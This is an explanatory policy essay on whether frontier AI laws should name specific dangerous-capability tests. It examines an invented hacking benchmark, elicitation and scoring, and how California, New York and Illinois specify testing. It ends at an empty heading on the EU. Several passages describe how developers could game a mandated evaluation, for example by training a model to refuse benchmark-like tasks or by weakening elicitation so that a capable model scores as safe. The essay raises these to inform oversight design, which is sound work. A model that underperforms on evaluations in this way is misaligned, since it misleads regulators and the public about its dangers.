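# Would Writing Specific AI Evaluations into Law Lock In an Immature Science?

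## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what would it mean to put one in law?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and government institutes run some of their own. Legislators who want to regulate these models must decide how much of this testing to specify. They can require developers to manage the risk but let them choose the method, or they can name the exact test and the score that triggers legal consequences. Opponents of naming tests fear that a statute would lock in an immature science. Others reply that developers who are free to choose a method can choose a weak one, and that nobody then knows what compliance requires. Both views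 depend on what the test contains and on what is meant by "putting it in law", which can mean several different things.

### Frontier models and how people test them

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the term frontier AI for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. In practice, these are the leading models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer first trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months, then refines it for particular uses, and finally combines it with other software to make a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.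 Developers don't program a model's abilities one by one, and some appear during training without being planned, so developers have to test the model to find out what it can do.

Many developers now publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Most of these frameworks contain if-then commitments. For example, a developer might commit to adding security measures and monitoring if a model turns out to be able to help novices create and use biological or chemical weapons. The level of ability that calls for the stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold. Thresholds are usually described in words, but tests yield numbers, so somebody has to connect the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The developer chooses a suite of tasks that represent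 the misuse it fears, decides which score corresponds to the threshold, and tests the model. A low score supports the argument that the model lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards.

The simplest kind of test is a question set. The model picks from multiple-choice answers or writes free answers, which a person or another language model grades against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. Agent tasks are closer to real work. The tester gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work step by step in a sealed-off computing environment until it finishes the job or runs out of budget. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or agent tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

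Red-teaming is less uniform, because experts play the adversary and try whatever seems promising to draw harmful output from the model. According to Shah and colleagues, red-teaming tests whether safeguards hold, while dangerous-capability evaluations test whether the model needs them. Other writers use the term more broadly. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists expert red-teaming among the principal methods for evaluating misuse, along with automated tests and human uplift trials. A legal duty to "red-team" a model would therefore need to define the term.

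Human uplift studies compare a group of people using the model with a group without it, which may have only internet search. If 30 percent of the assisted group and 20 percent of the other group completed a laboratory exercise, the uplift would be ten percentage points. Question sets and agent tasks cannot measure uplift because they test the model alone. Red-teaming reports rarely include such a comparison either, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026).

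### One evaluation taken apart

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would let a small criminal group break into a hospital's network. It plans to use Gatehouse, a benchmark invented for this example, which consists of 40 simulated computer networks. In each network, the designers have hidden a line of text that the model can read only by breaking in.

The developer has to start with a risk scenario, and especially with who the attackers are. Zhang proposes describing them by six attributes (technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time) and argues that evaluators routinely leave such assumptions unstated. A test built around three people with ordinary IT skills, $20,000 and a month to spend would look quite different from one built around a state intelligence service, which could supply most of the skill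 itself and might need the model only for the hardest steps.

The tasks use 40 simulated networks to stand in for a hospital's network. How well they do so affects the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability or risk that its users think it measures. For example, if nobody defends the simulated networks, they may be easier to enter than a real one.

The developer must also decide which version of the model to test, and with which safeguards. An earlier version may comply with harmful requests that a later one refuses, and the finished product may add filters. If the model refuses to attack 30 of the 40 networks, the low score reflects the refusals and leaves the underlying ability unknown. That score may still be useful for a product that runs only on the company's own servers. It is much less useful for a model that anyone can download, because users can train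 the refusals away.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. The developer could give the model a bare instruction, or spend weeks improving the prompts and building hacking tools for it. Even a diligent tester needs rules for this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to tune their prompts on one part of the items, typically 70 to 80 percent, and to report results only on items they kept apart. In Gatehouse, this would leave about 8 to 12 networks for the final score.

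The scoring method can decide the outcome. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any given network on a single attempt, and that the attempts are independent. With one attempt at each network, it solves an average of 4 networks out of 40. If it instead gets ten attempts at each network, and a network counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, its score rises. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, each with probability *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For ten attempts that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, which gives an expected score of 26 networks out of 40. Both scores are correct, but the higher one applies to a criminal who can retry all night unnoticed, and the lower one to a criminal who has a single chance before an alarm goes off.

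The last part of the evaluation is the pass mark, which is a ceiling in a dangerous-capability evaluation because a high score is the bad result. If the developer has decided that solving half the networks would signal danger, the same model scores well below that mark when its attempts are averaged, and well above it when one success in ten attempts counts as solving a network.

Suppose a legislature writes, "Developers must test their models on Gatehouse." This fixes the tasks and probably how to check a single attempt, but not who the attackers are, whether the safeguards are on, how much effort goes into elicitation, how many attempts count or what score matters. One company could run its release version once, with a bare prompt. Another could remove the refusals and allow ten attempts with good tools. Both would have obeyed the law, but nobody could sensibly compare their scores. Carro,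 Mester and colleagues (2025) break evaluations down in much the same way in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, and for this reason they recommend that testers report how they accessed the model, its settings, any extra tools and the computing budget.

A drafter could write the whole procedure into the law, including the prompts. Identical prompts make results easier to compare, but they may hide some models' abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a prompt that works badly on a given model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one. The drafter would have to decide whether comparable results matter more than finding out what each model can do.

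### Five levels of legal detail

Schuett and colleagues place legal requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles to specific rules. Five levels on that spectrum are useful for discussing frontier model testing, and each is illustrated here with an invented clause.

1. *A duty to manage risk.* "Developers must keep catastrophic risks from their models at an acceptable level." Nothing in the clause mentions testing, though a developer would find it hard to comply without any.
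2. *A list of risks to assess.* "Developers must assess whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks." The subject is now fixed, and the method is still free.
3. *Quality requirements for testing.* "Testers must switch off safeguards, use tools and computing comparable to a capable attacker's, and keep records that allow an outside expert to repeat the test."
4. *A named test.* "Developers must run Gatehouse, version 1.0, and report the score."
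5. *A named test with a pass mark.* "Developers must not release a model that solves 20 or more of the 40 Gatehouse networks."

Clauses at the first three levels are open duties, which leave the choice of test to the developer or evaluator within increasingly narrow limits. Clauses at the last two levels identify a particular test. The step from the fourth level to the fifth is larger than it looks. At the fourth, the law requires developers only to run Gatehouse and report the score, which a regulator or the developer can weigh against other evidence. At the fifth, the law sets a pass mark, so the outcome depends on the score alone, and anything that affects the score, such as the number of attempts, matters legally.

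The levels rank clauses by how precisely they identify a test, not by how strict they are. A developer might well find the third clause harder to satisfy than the fourth, because its quality requirements govern safeguards and elicitation, which the bare instruction to run Gatehouse leaves open. A legislature can also use different levels within one law. It could name a test for cyberattacks and keep to an open duty for biological weapons, or name a test and attach quality requirements to it. Schuett and colleagues argue more generally that the right level of detail differs from one requirement to the next and can change over time.

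### Where the detail can sit

A test can also have legal force, or something close to it, without appearing in a statute. The main kinds of document that could contain a test differ in who can rewrite them.

| Instrument | Who writes it and can change it | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, by a new vote | Binding |
| Agency regulation | A ministry or agency, within the powers that a statute gives it | Binding |
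| Technical standard | A standards organisation, often through committees in which companies take part | Voluntary, unless a law adopts it |
| Code of practice | Often a regulator, with industry and outside experts | Usually a recognised way to meet a statutory duty |
| Guidance | The agency that issues it | Advice, not binding by itself |
| Licence | The regulator that grants it, within its statutory powers | Binding on the holder, through its conditions |

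The details vary by country. Schuett and colleagues expect legislation to generally take the longest to change, but they warn that voluntary standards can also be slow when many parties have to agree. Guidance has the simplest procedure. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, released draft guidelines on benchmark testing in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. CAISI can revise the guidelines without a vote in Congress, but developers are free to ignore them.

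Normally, a statute sets a broad duty, an agency's regulation makes it more specific, and a standard or code supplies the technical details. How detailed to make a rule and which instrument to put it in are separate decisions. A pass mark is equally specific in a statute or a licence condition, but correcting the statute takes a new vote, while a regulator with the necessary powers could amend the licence without one.

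Lawmakers and agencies can also adopt a test without describing it, through incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document part of a legal text by citing it. US agencies use this technique widely. The Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018) explains that it lets them meet their duty to publish rules by referring to material already published elsewhere. According to *Standards, Regulations and Incorporation by Reference*, an article from the standards organisation ASTM, a standard that an agency incorporates into a regulation becomes mandatory, as if the agency had reprinted it in full. Such standards include methods for testing product safety.

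A law can incorporate a document statically or dynamically. Static incorporation adopts the document as it stood on one date. Suppose a regulation cites version 1.0 of Gatehouse, and the benchmark's maintainers later discover three networks in which a model can find the hidden text without breaking in. They fix the fault in version 1.1, but developers must keep running version 1.0 until the agency amends its regulation, which for a US federal agency means publishing a notice and changing the Code of Federal Regulations. Dynamic incorporation adopts each revision automatically, so version 1.1 would bind developers as soon as it came out. The maintainers, perhaps a company or a university group, could then change a legal duty without a vote or public notice. Some legal systems restrict dynamic incorporation for this kind of reason. *Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer, 2013) discusses the legal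 prohibitions on it in US federal rules as part of the wider difficulty of keeping such rules current, and also considers confining standards to appendices and guidance.

A law can refer to a test without making it compulsory. *Incorporation by Reference*, a Federal Register document available on vLex, describes a petition that distinguished regulations that require a standard from those that name it as one way to comply. Under the EU's similar presumption of conformity, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body counts as complying with the law behind it, unless someone shows otherwise. A safe harbour is a rule under which following a stated method counts as compliance or limits liability. If Gatehouse had that status, a developer could run it and rely on the result, or use a different test and have to show that it was good enough.

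## What are the arguments for and against naming tests, and who makes them?

Someone can oppose naming specific tests in law without opposing testing. The two sides disagree mainly about whose choice of test to distrust more, the legislature's or the developer's.

### The lock-in argument

The case against naming tests has four premises:

1. Current tests are unreliable guides to whether a model is dangerous.
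2. Researchers will develop better tests sooner than legislators can amend the law.
3. Once the law requires a test, developers work towards a good result on it, and the result becomes less informative.
4. Passing the test becomes a safe harbour, so developers stop there.

If all four hold, naming tests now would leave society with worse testing than an open duty would.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) support the premise that current AI evaluations are unreliable. California's governor convened their expert group after vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill. They call current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and find no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to human abilities. They also warn that multiple-choice exams written for people may be a poor proxy for what a model can do in actual use.

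In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that evaluation methods go out of date "within months" and that rigid government standards would therefore be especially counterproductive. It offered no figures or examples.

These two premises do not by themselves show that naming a test in law makes testing worse. If the law names Gatehouse version 1.0 and the field moves on, developers must waste money running an obsolete benchmark and reporting a number nobody needs, but they can still run better tests as well. A named test makes testing worse only if it displaces better tests or misleads the people who rely on its result. The argument therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about optimisation and safe harbours.

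The assumption about optimisation is an application of Goodhart's law. In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People often shorten this to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A test score is useful because it normally tracks the ability that matters. Someone who needs a better score can improve that ability or change something else that affects the score, and the second is often easier.

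In a dangerous-capability evaluation, developers are under pressure to get a lower score. Suppose a model solves 24 of the 40 Gatehouse networks and the law forbids release at 20 or above. The developer could reduce the model's hacking ability in general, but customers who use it to find flaws in their own software would object. Instead, it could train the model to refuse tasks that resemble Gatehouse, or put less work into elicitation. Either change might bring the score down to 15 and leave the model almost as helpful to a criminal as before. An engineer who tries several configurations and keeps the first one that passes will produce the same effect, even if nobody acts dishonestly.

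The pressure is much weaker if the law only requires developers to report the score and sets no pass mark. A government tester could also make the tasks harder to train for by keeping them secret or replacing them regularly. The problem remains under an open duty, because a developer that has set its own capability threshold may have to delay a product if the model crosses it, which gives the developer a reason to prefer a low score on the test it chose.

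The legislature partly decides whether passing the test gives a developer a safe harbour. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that compliance with a federal regime should give developers no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law. Even without that protection, executives might see little reason to pay for further tests after a pass, and a jury might regard a company that did what the legislature asked as careful. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, suggest letting courts compare a defendant's safety documentation with that of other developers. Under such a rule, a company that ran only the required test while its competitors ran better ones would be taking a legal risk.

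### What a named test could lock in

Writers on both sides use "lock-in" to mean at least three things: a legal requirement that outlives its usefulness, a company habit that is expensive to change, and a research field that keeps working on the wrong measure. Repealing the legal requirement would not necessarily change the company's habit or the field's focus.

The legal requirement is the simplest to deal with, because a legislature can give it an expiry date or let an agency revise it. Bommasani and colleagues advise that any threshold in AI policy should come with a way to replace the metric as well as adjust its value. For Gatehouse, a power to lower the pass mark from 20 networks to 10 would be little help if the benchmark no longer measured hacking ability.

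Company practice changes more slowly than the text of a regulation. A developer that has to run Gatehouse builds software for it, trains staff to use it and accumulates scores from older models that it will want to compare with those of newer ones. All of this remains after the requirement is repealed. It can also build up without any law when a benchmark becomes popular.

The effect on research may be the most serious. Casper and colleagues describe benchmarks as the main scaffolding of progress in AI, and they warn that standardised, portable measures often track real-world effects poorly. They cite a systematic study which found that many benchmarks meant to assess whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected the models' general capability. If the law required Gatehouse scores from developers, funders and researchers might spend years refining Gatehouse when they should be replacing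 it. The attention could also expose its faults sooner, and Goodhart's law alone doesn't imply either outcome.

The early internet, which Bommasani and colleagues use as a case study, complicates the lock-in argument. Its designers wrote the original protocols for a small community of users who trusted each other. Researchers were already calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all the computers on the network within a day. The weaknesses survived the internet's growth into a commercial system, and by then the chance to secure its foundations had passed. The lock-in came from early technical choices that policymakers had left alone, not from a law. Legislators who leave AI testing open could likewise end up with whatever tests developers adopted first.

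### The case against leaving the method open

The main objection to an open duty is that it lets the regulated company select its evidence. Suppose there are five tests of hacking ability, and a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of looking safe on any one of them. If the law names one test, the model has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the developer can run all five and rely on the most favourable result, the chance that at least one makes the model look safe is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent, assuming the results are independent.

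Real tests of the same ability would tend to agree, so a developer would gain less by choosing among them. But the developer also chooses the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, and each choice is another chance to get a reassuring result. Requiring developers to publish every result would help, and the law could do this without naming a test. Naming a single test also has a weakness that a mixture of tests avoids. If Gatehouse misses some kind of attack, it misses it in every company's models.

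Companies that hire outside evaluators can still influence the results through their choice of evaluator. Anthropic's 2026 framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the evaluators who will demand the least and judge most generously. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

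Results from different tests are also hard to compare. Suppose one company reports a score of 12 networks out of 40 on Gatehouse, another reports 55 percent on a set of written questions, and another describes what its red team tried. A regulator could not tell from these reports which model would help an attacker most, or whether the industry's models had become more dangerous since last year. A common test would make both judgments easier, provided that the law or the regulator also fixed how developers ran it.

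An open duty can also leave a regulator with little to enforce. A regulator can fairly easily show that a company did not run Gatehouse, but would find it much harder to show that the assessment the company did run was inadequate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), for example, holds companies to the commitments in their own frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify that they comply. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

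That complaint is mostly about verification, and naming a test would not resolve it, because somebody would still have to check that the company had run Gatehouse properly. ARI also objects to developers writing the rules alone. Its minimum conditions for a federal law accept that developers' expertise should inform safety standards, but ARI argues that companies that gain from weak oversight should not write their own obligations. An agency or an independent body could set the standards instead, without a statute naming any benchmark.

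### The cost of waiting for better tests

Casper and colleagues argue against waiting for tests to mature before legislating, because some of the evidence legislators are waiting for may never exist unless the law requires developers to assess and document risks. Developers hold much of the relevant information, and common legal advice warns companies against writing down dangers that an opposing lawyer could later use in court.

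They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work. Banning a release is an example of the first, and requiring a risk assessment and a report is an example of the second. They think limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these help produce the missing knowledge.

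Under this distinction, a duty to run Gatehouse and report the score is a process rule, while a pass mark is a substantive rule. Uncertainty about what Gatehouse measures is a much stronger argument against a pass mark than against a duty to report.

Even so, the argument supports compulsory testing better than compulsory use of a particular test. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that governments could adopt without waiting, none of which names a test. The measures include internal risk assessments and independent assessments, with reports on the assessors' access, methods and findings. They also say that process rules are generally a light burden, which is plausible for registering a model or filing a report. Requiring a bad test could do more harm than extra paperwork, because a low score might wrongly reassure people.

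Their comparison with tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research in order to delay regulation, has a similar limit. Bommasani and colleagues describe how studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, while manufacturers paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty, and the first US regulation, a one-line warning on cigarette packets, came in 1966. The tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, whereas with AI the tests that are supposed to supply the evidence are also in doubt. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a regulated industry's calls for delay, but it cannot show that Gatehouse works.

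### Rules, standards and a handful of developers

Legal scholars have a general theory of when detail in a law is worth its cost. They distinguish a "rule", such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, which fixes in advance what the law requires, from a "standard", such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which leaves that to be decided later. A "standard" in this sense is different from a technical standard. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand, but that standards cost more to use, because each person, and later each judge or official, has to work out what the law demands.

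The speed limit is a good rule because millions of people drive, their situations are similar and the physics of a collision does not change. The effort of setting it is spread over a great many journeys. Detailed rules are worth the effort when conduct is frequent and uniform and knowledge about it is stable.

Frontier AI developers release few models, which weakens the case for naming a test in law. A named test costs more to write and validate than an open duty but saves money each time somebody applies the law, so it must be used enough times before it goes out of date to recover the extra cost. If, to use invented figures, the extra cost is $6 million and each use saves $200,000, the test needs more than 30 uses to save money overall. Five developers that each release four covered models a year would use it 20 times annually. A test that stays informative for six months would be used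 10 times and lose $4 million, while one that lasts three years would be used 60 times and save $6 million. The result therefore depends on how long tests last, and it would change if an agency could update the test cheaply.

This calculation covers administrative costs but not the cost of a catastrophe. One successful attack that a better test would have predicted could outweigh all the savings. So could an attack that got through because the developer, under an open duty, chose a weak test.

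Frontier models are only partly uniform. Many can attempt the same tasks, but they differ in the tools they use, the prompts that suit them and the way their developers release them. A single test could therefore treat a harmless model as dangerous and miss a dangerous one. The case for naming tests now is weakest on stability, because AI models change quickly and testers have not had long to learn by trial and error. Bommasani and colleagues offer building codes as a contrast. California's limits on stairs are extremely prescriptive, with a maximum step height of 7.5 inches and a minimum depth of 10, yet builders put up houses every day. Such specific limits are workable because human legs change very slowly and the codes developed through long trial and error.

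However, the small number of developers is also an argument against open duties. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers a regulator that does not know each company's compliance costs. Under a standard, the regulator can watch what companies do and then set a more suitable requirement. But a company that is large relative to the market will choose its behaviour to influence that requirement. If a regulator plans to base its definition of adequate testing on what five developers currently do, each of them has a reason to limit its testing. Companies cannot influence a rule fixed in advance in this way, though they can still lobby over its drafting.

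Kaplow also treats how detailed a requirement is as a separate question from when the details are set, which allows a compromise. An agency could approve each developer's testing plan before a release. The plan could be very specific, and the developer would know beforehand what it had to do, but no statute would have to name a test.

### Who holds which position

Many in the US policy debate have settled on open duties, at least as a first step. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on laws that require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

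Bommasani and colleagues do not endorse or oppose any particular bill. They favour a "trust but verify" approach, in which the law draws on developers' expertise because developers know their own systems best, but outsiders can check what developers claim. They think technology can thrive under rules that are specific and prescriptive for a particular reason, and they suggest that states could use federal AI institutions to carry out standardised risk evaluations.

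In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) apply that approach to SB 53. They recognise that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and that acting too late could leave society exposed. They support letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify the results, and they expect California's early decisions, including how detailed company frameworks should be, to shape its risk management for years. The report is not wholly independent of the California report, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report and helped write *Trust but Verify*. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

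Some developers now accept compulsory testing. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed, would require a CAISI evaluation before release without letting the agency block deployment. Anthropic's change of position is easier to follow because it has published two proposals eleven months apart.

In July 2025 Anthropic asked for a transparency law. Large developers would publish a framework explaining how they assess severe risks. With each new model, they would also publish a system card, a report summarising their tests and results. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. The requirements would start out light and flexible, and would adapt as experts agreed on better practice.

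By June 2026, Anthropic wanted the law to require much more. Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Within six months of enactment, they would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, with access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, and set out several options for doing so. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of these proposals, it wrote that rapid progress had made transparency alone insufficient.

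Anthropic clearly changed its mind about how much power government should have, but it did not contradict itself on naming tests. The 2026 framework specifies the risks that developers must test for and requires an independent evaluation, but developers and evaluators still choose the tests. It would let an agency intervene over a model's danger if the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found significant catastrophic risk, and it sets no fixed score for that finding. The agency could also publish guidance and keep it current.

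Each proposal has some internal tension, though. In 2025 Anthropic listed "evaluation performance" among the thresholds that could determine which models the law covers, in a document that also said evaluation methods become outdated within months. Using that threshold would have required someone to specify the evaluation. The 2026 framework uses computing power and a company's revenue or spending to decide who is covered, but suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. It also asks the agency to hold models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards. To do that, the agency would need results it could compare across companies, which would be hard to get if every developer and evaluator used a different test.

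## How do frontier AI laws and bills specify testing now?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws on frontier AI, and none of them names a benchmark. Neither does the most demanding state proposal, which the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026. All of them impose open-ended duties, but these differ widely. California requires developers to describe how they test and then follow that description. The EU's code of practice also covers how hard testers must work to bring out a model's abilities, how much time they need and when outsiders must test the model too.

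### California requires an explanation

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to hire an auditor every year starting in 2026. The bill did not name any benchmarks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and a year later he signed the much narrower SB 53, which is now law.

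The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on large frontier developers, defined by computing power and revenue. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing its approach to ten subjects. On testing, the framework must cover how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, reviews the assessments before deploying a model, uses third parties, and manages risks from its own staff's use of its models. For each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

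The verb "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could arguably meet the requirement on third parties by stating in its framework that it seldom hires outside evaluators and explaining why. The law also sets no interval for testing. Developers report on their assessments when they release a model. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

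The definition of catastrophic risk probably influences the tests more than the list of duties does. The California Legislature defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

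Under this wording, an attack on the hospital's network may fall outside the cyberattack category if three criminals direct the model step by step, because a human is overseeing it. If they type one instruction and leave the model unsupervised, the attack probably falls inside. Gatehouse, in which the model works alone, suits the second case better. The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A question set that checks whether a model knows textbook biology would therefore reveal little about the risk the law defines. A developer would need to compare the model's help with what people can already find, as a human uplift study does, although the law never mentions such studies.

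SB 53 can still make a particular test binding on a particular company, because a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promises to run Gatehouse 1.0 with ten attempts at each network, and to add safeguards if the model solves 20 or more, the developer has to keep that promise until it changes the framework. Updating the test is easy, because the developer can change the framework on its own initiative as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, the penalty gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague frameworks, since a company that promises only "appropriate cyber testing" has fewer specific commitments to break.

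SB 53 belongs at the second of the five levels of legal detail, a list of risks to assess. This placement slightly overstates the law's detail, because SB 53 specifies the risks but regulates their assessment only through a framework that the developer writes.

### New York asks for more detail

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In March 2026 she signed amendments that addressed this objection by aligning the Act with SB 53.

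The amendments made the Act less specific about testing. The original required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that lacks this requirement. The new text has the same ten subjects and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A framework that said only that the company runs suitable tests would probably fail this requirement, while one that described a weak test at length would probably meet it.

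The New York State Senate also gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to adopt regulations to implement the Act. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to make developers report how many attempts they allowed or whether they removed a model's refusals. Requiring every developer to run Gatehouse would be harder to justify as a reporting rule, although the text does not explicitly rule it out. For now the Act stays at the second level, but the office could move the reporting of tests towards the third.

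### Illinois adds an audit, which is different from an evaluation

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception of Illinois's audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from January 2028.

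Legislators in the other two states had considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but this provision was removed to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators in New York removed a similar requirement after months of talks heavily influenced by industry.

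The Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of the developer's compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework and reporting duties. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report must also give the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. None of these requirements obliges the auditor to find out what the model can do, though people often describe the audits as checks on the model. DLA Piper, for example, refers to "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models".

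The difference can be large. Take the model that solves about 4 of the 40 Gatehouse networks with one attempt at each and about 26 with ten. Suppose its developer's framework promises one attempt per network and sets the danger threshold at 20 solved networks. The developer runs the test, gets the low score and releases the model. An auditor would read the logs, confirm that the company ran the promised test and applied the promised threshold, and report substantial compliance. An independent evaluator who decided that criminals could retry many times would allow ten attempts and expect a score of about 26. The company would have a clean audit and a model that exceeds the company's own danger threshold under a more realistic test. A developer with a harmless model could also get a bad audit because it kept poor records.

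The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related kinds of outside review. This is a reasonable description of the field, but legislators have to choose among the four. An audit holds companies to their promises but does little to show whether those promises were any good, and it works only if the promises are clear enough to check.

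An Illinois auditor might occasionally have to look more closely at the tests. The section of the Act that auditors check compliance with forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so an auditor may want to know whether the test results support what the company has published. The Act also requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But while it gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", it does not mention access to the model.

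Industry groups criticised the audit requirement as too open-ended. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade association NetChoice told legislators that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. The Act does require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and it caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. NetChoice's objection would be stronger if the Act required auditors to judge the quality of the tests. Checking whether a company did what it promised is more familiar work, since auditors in other fields have long examined internal controls.

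SB 315 provides one way for a named test to become binding without a new state law. The responsible Illinois agency must designate any federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions, including incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then choose to comply with SB 315 by meeting the designated federal requirements, but it violates SB 315 if it fails to meet them. If Congress passed a qualifying law that required Gatehouse, a developer that chose this option would have to run Gatehouse to satisfy Illinois. California and New York have similar clauses, but theirs cover only incident reporting.

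Like the other two state laws, SB 315 is at the second level. Its audit makes the duty easier to enforce but adds no quality requirements for the tests. California may require third-party safety auditors. In early December, Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on a new bill, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

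### The EU sets standards for the testing

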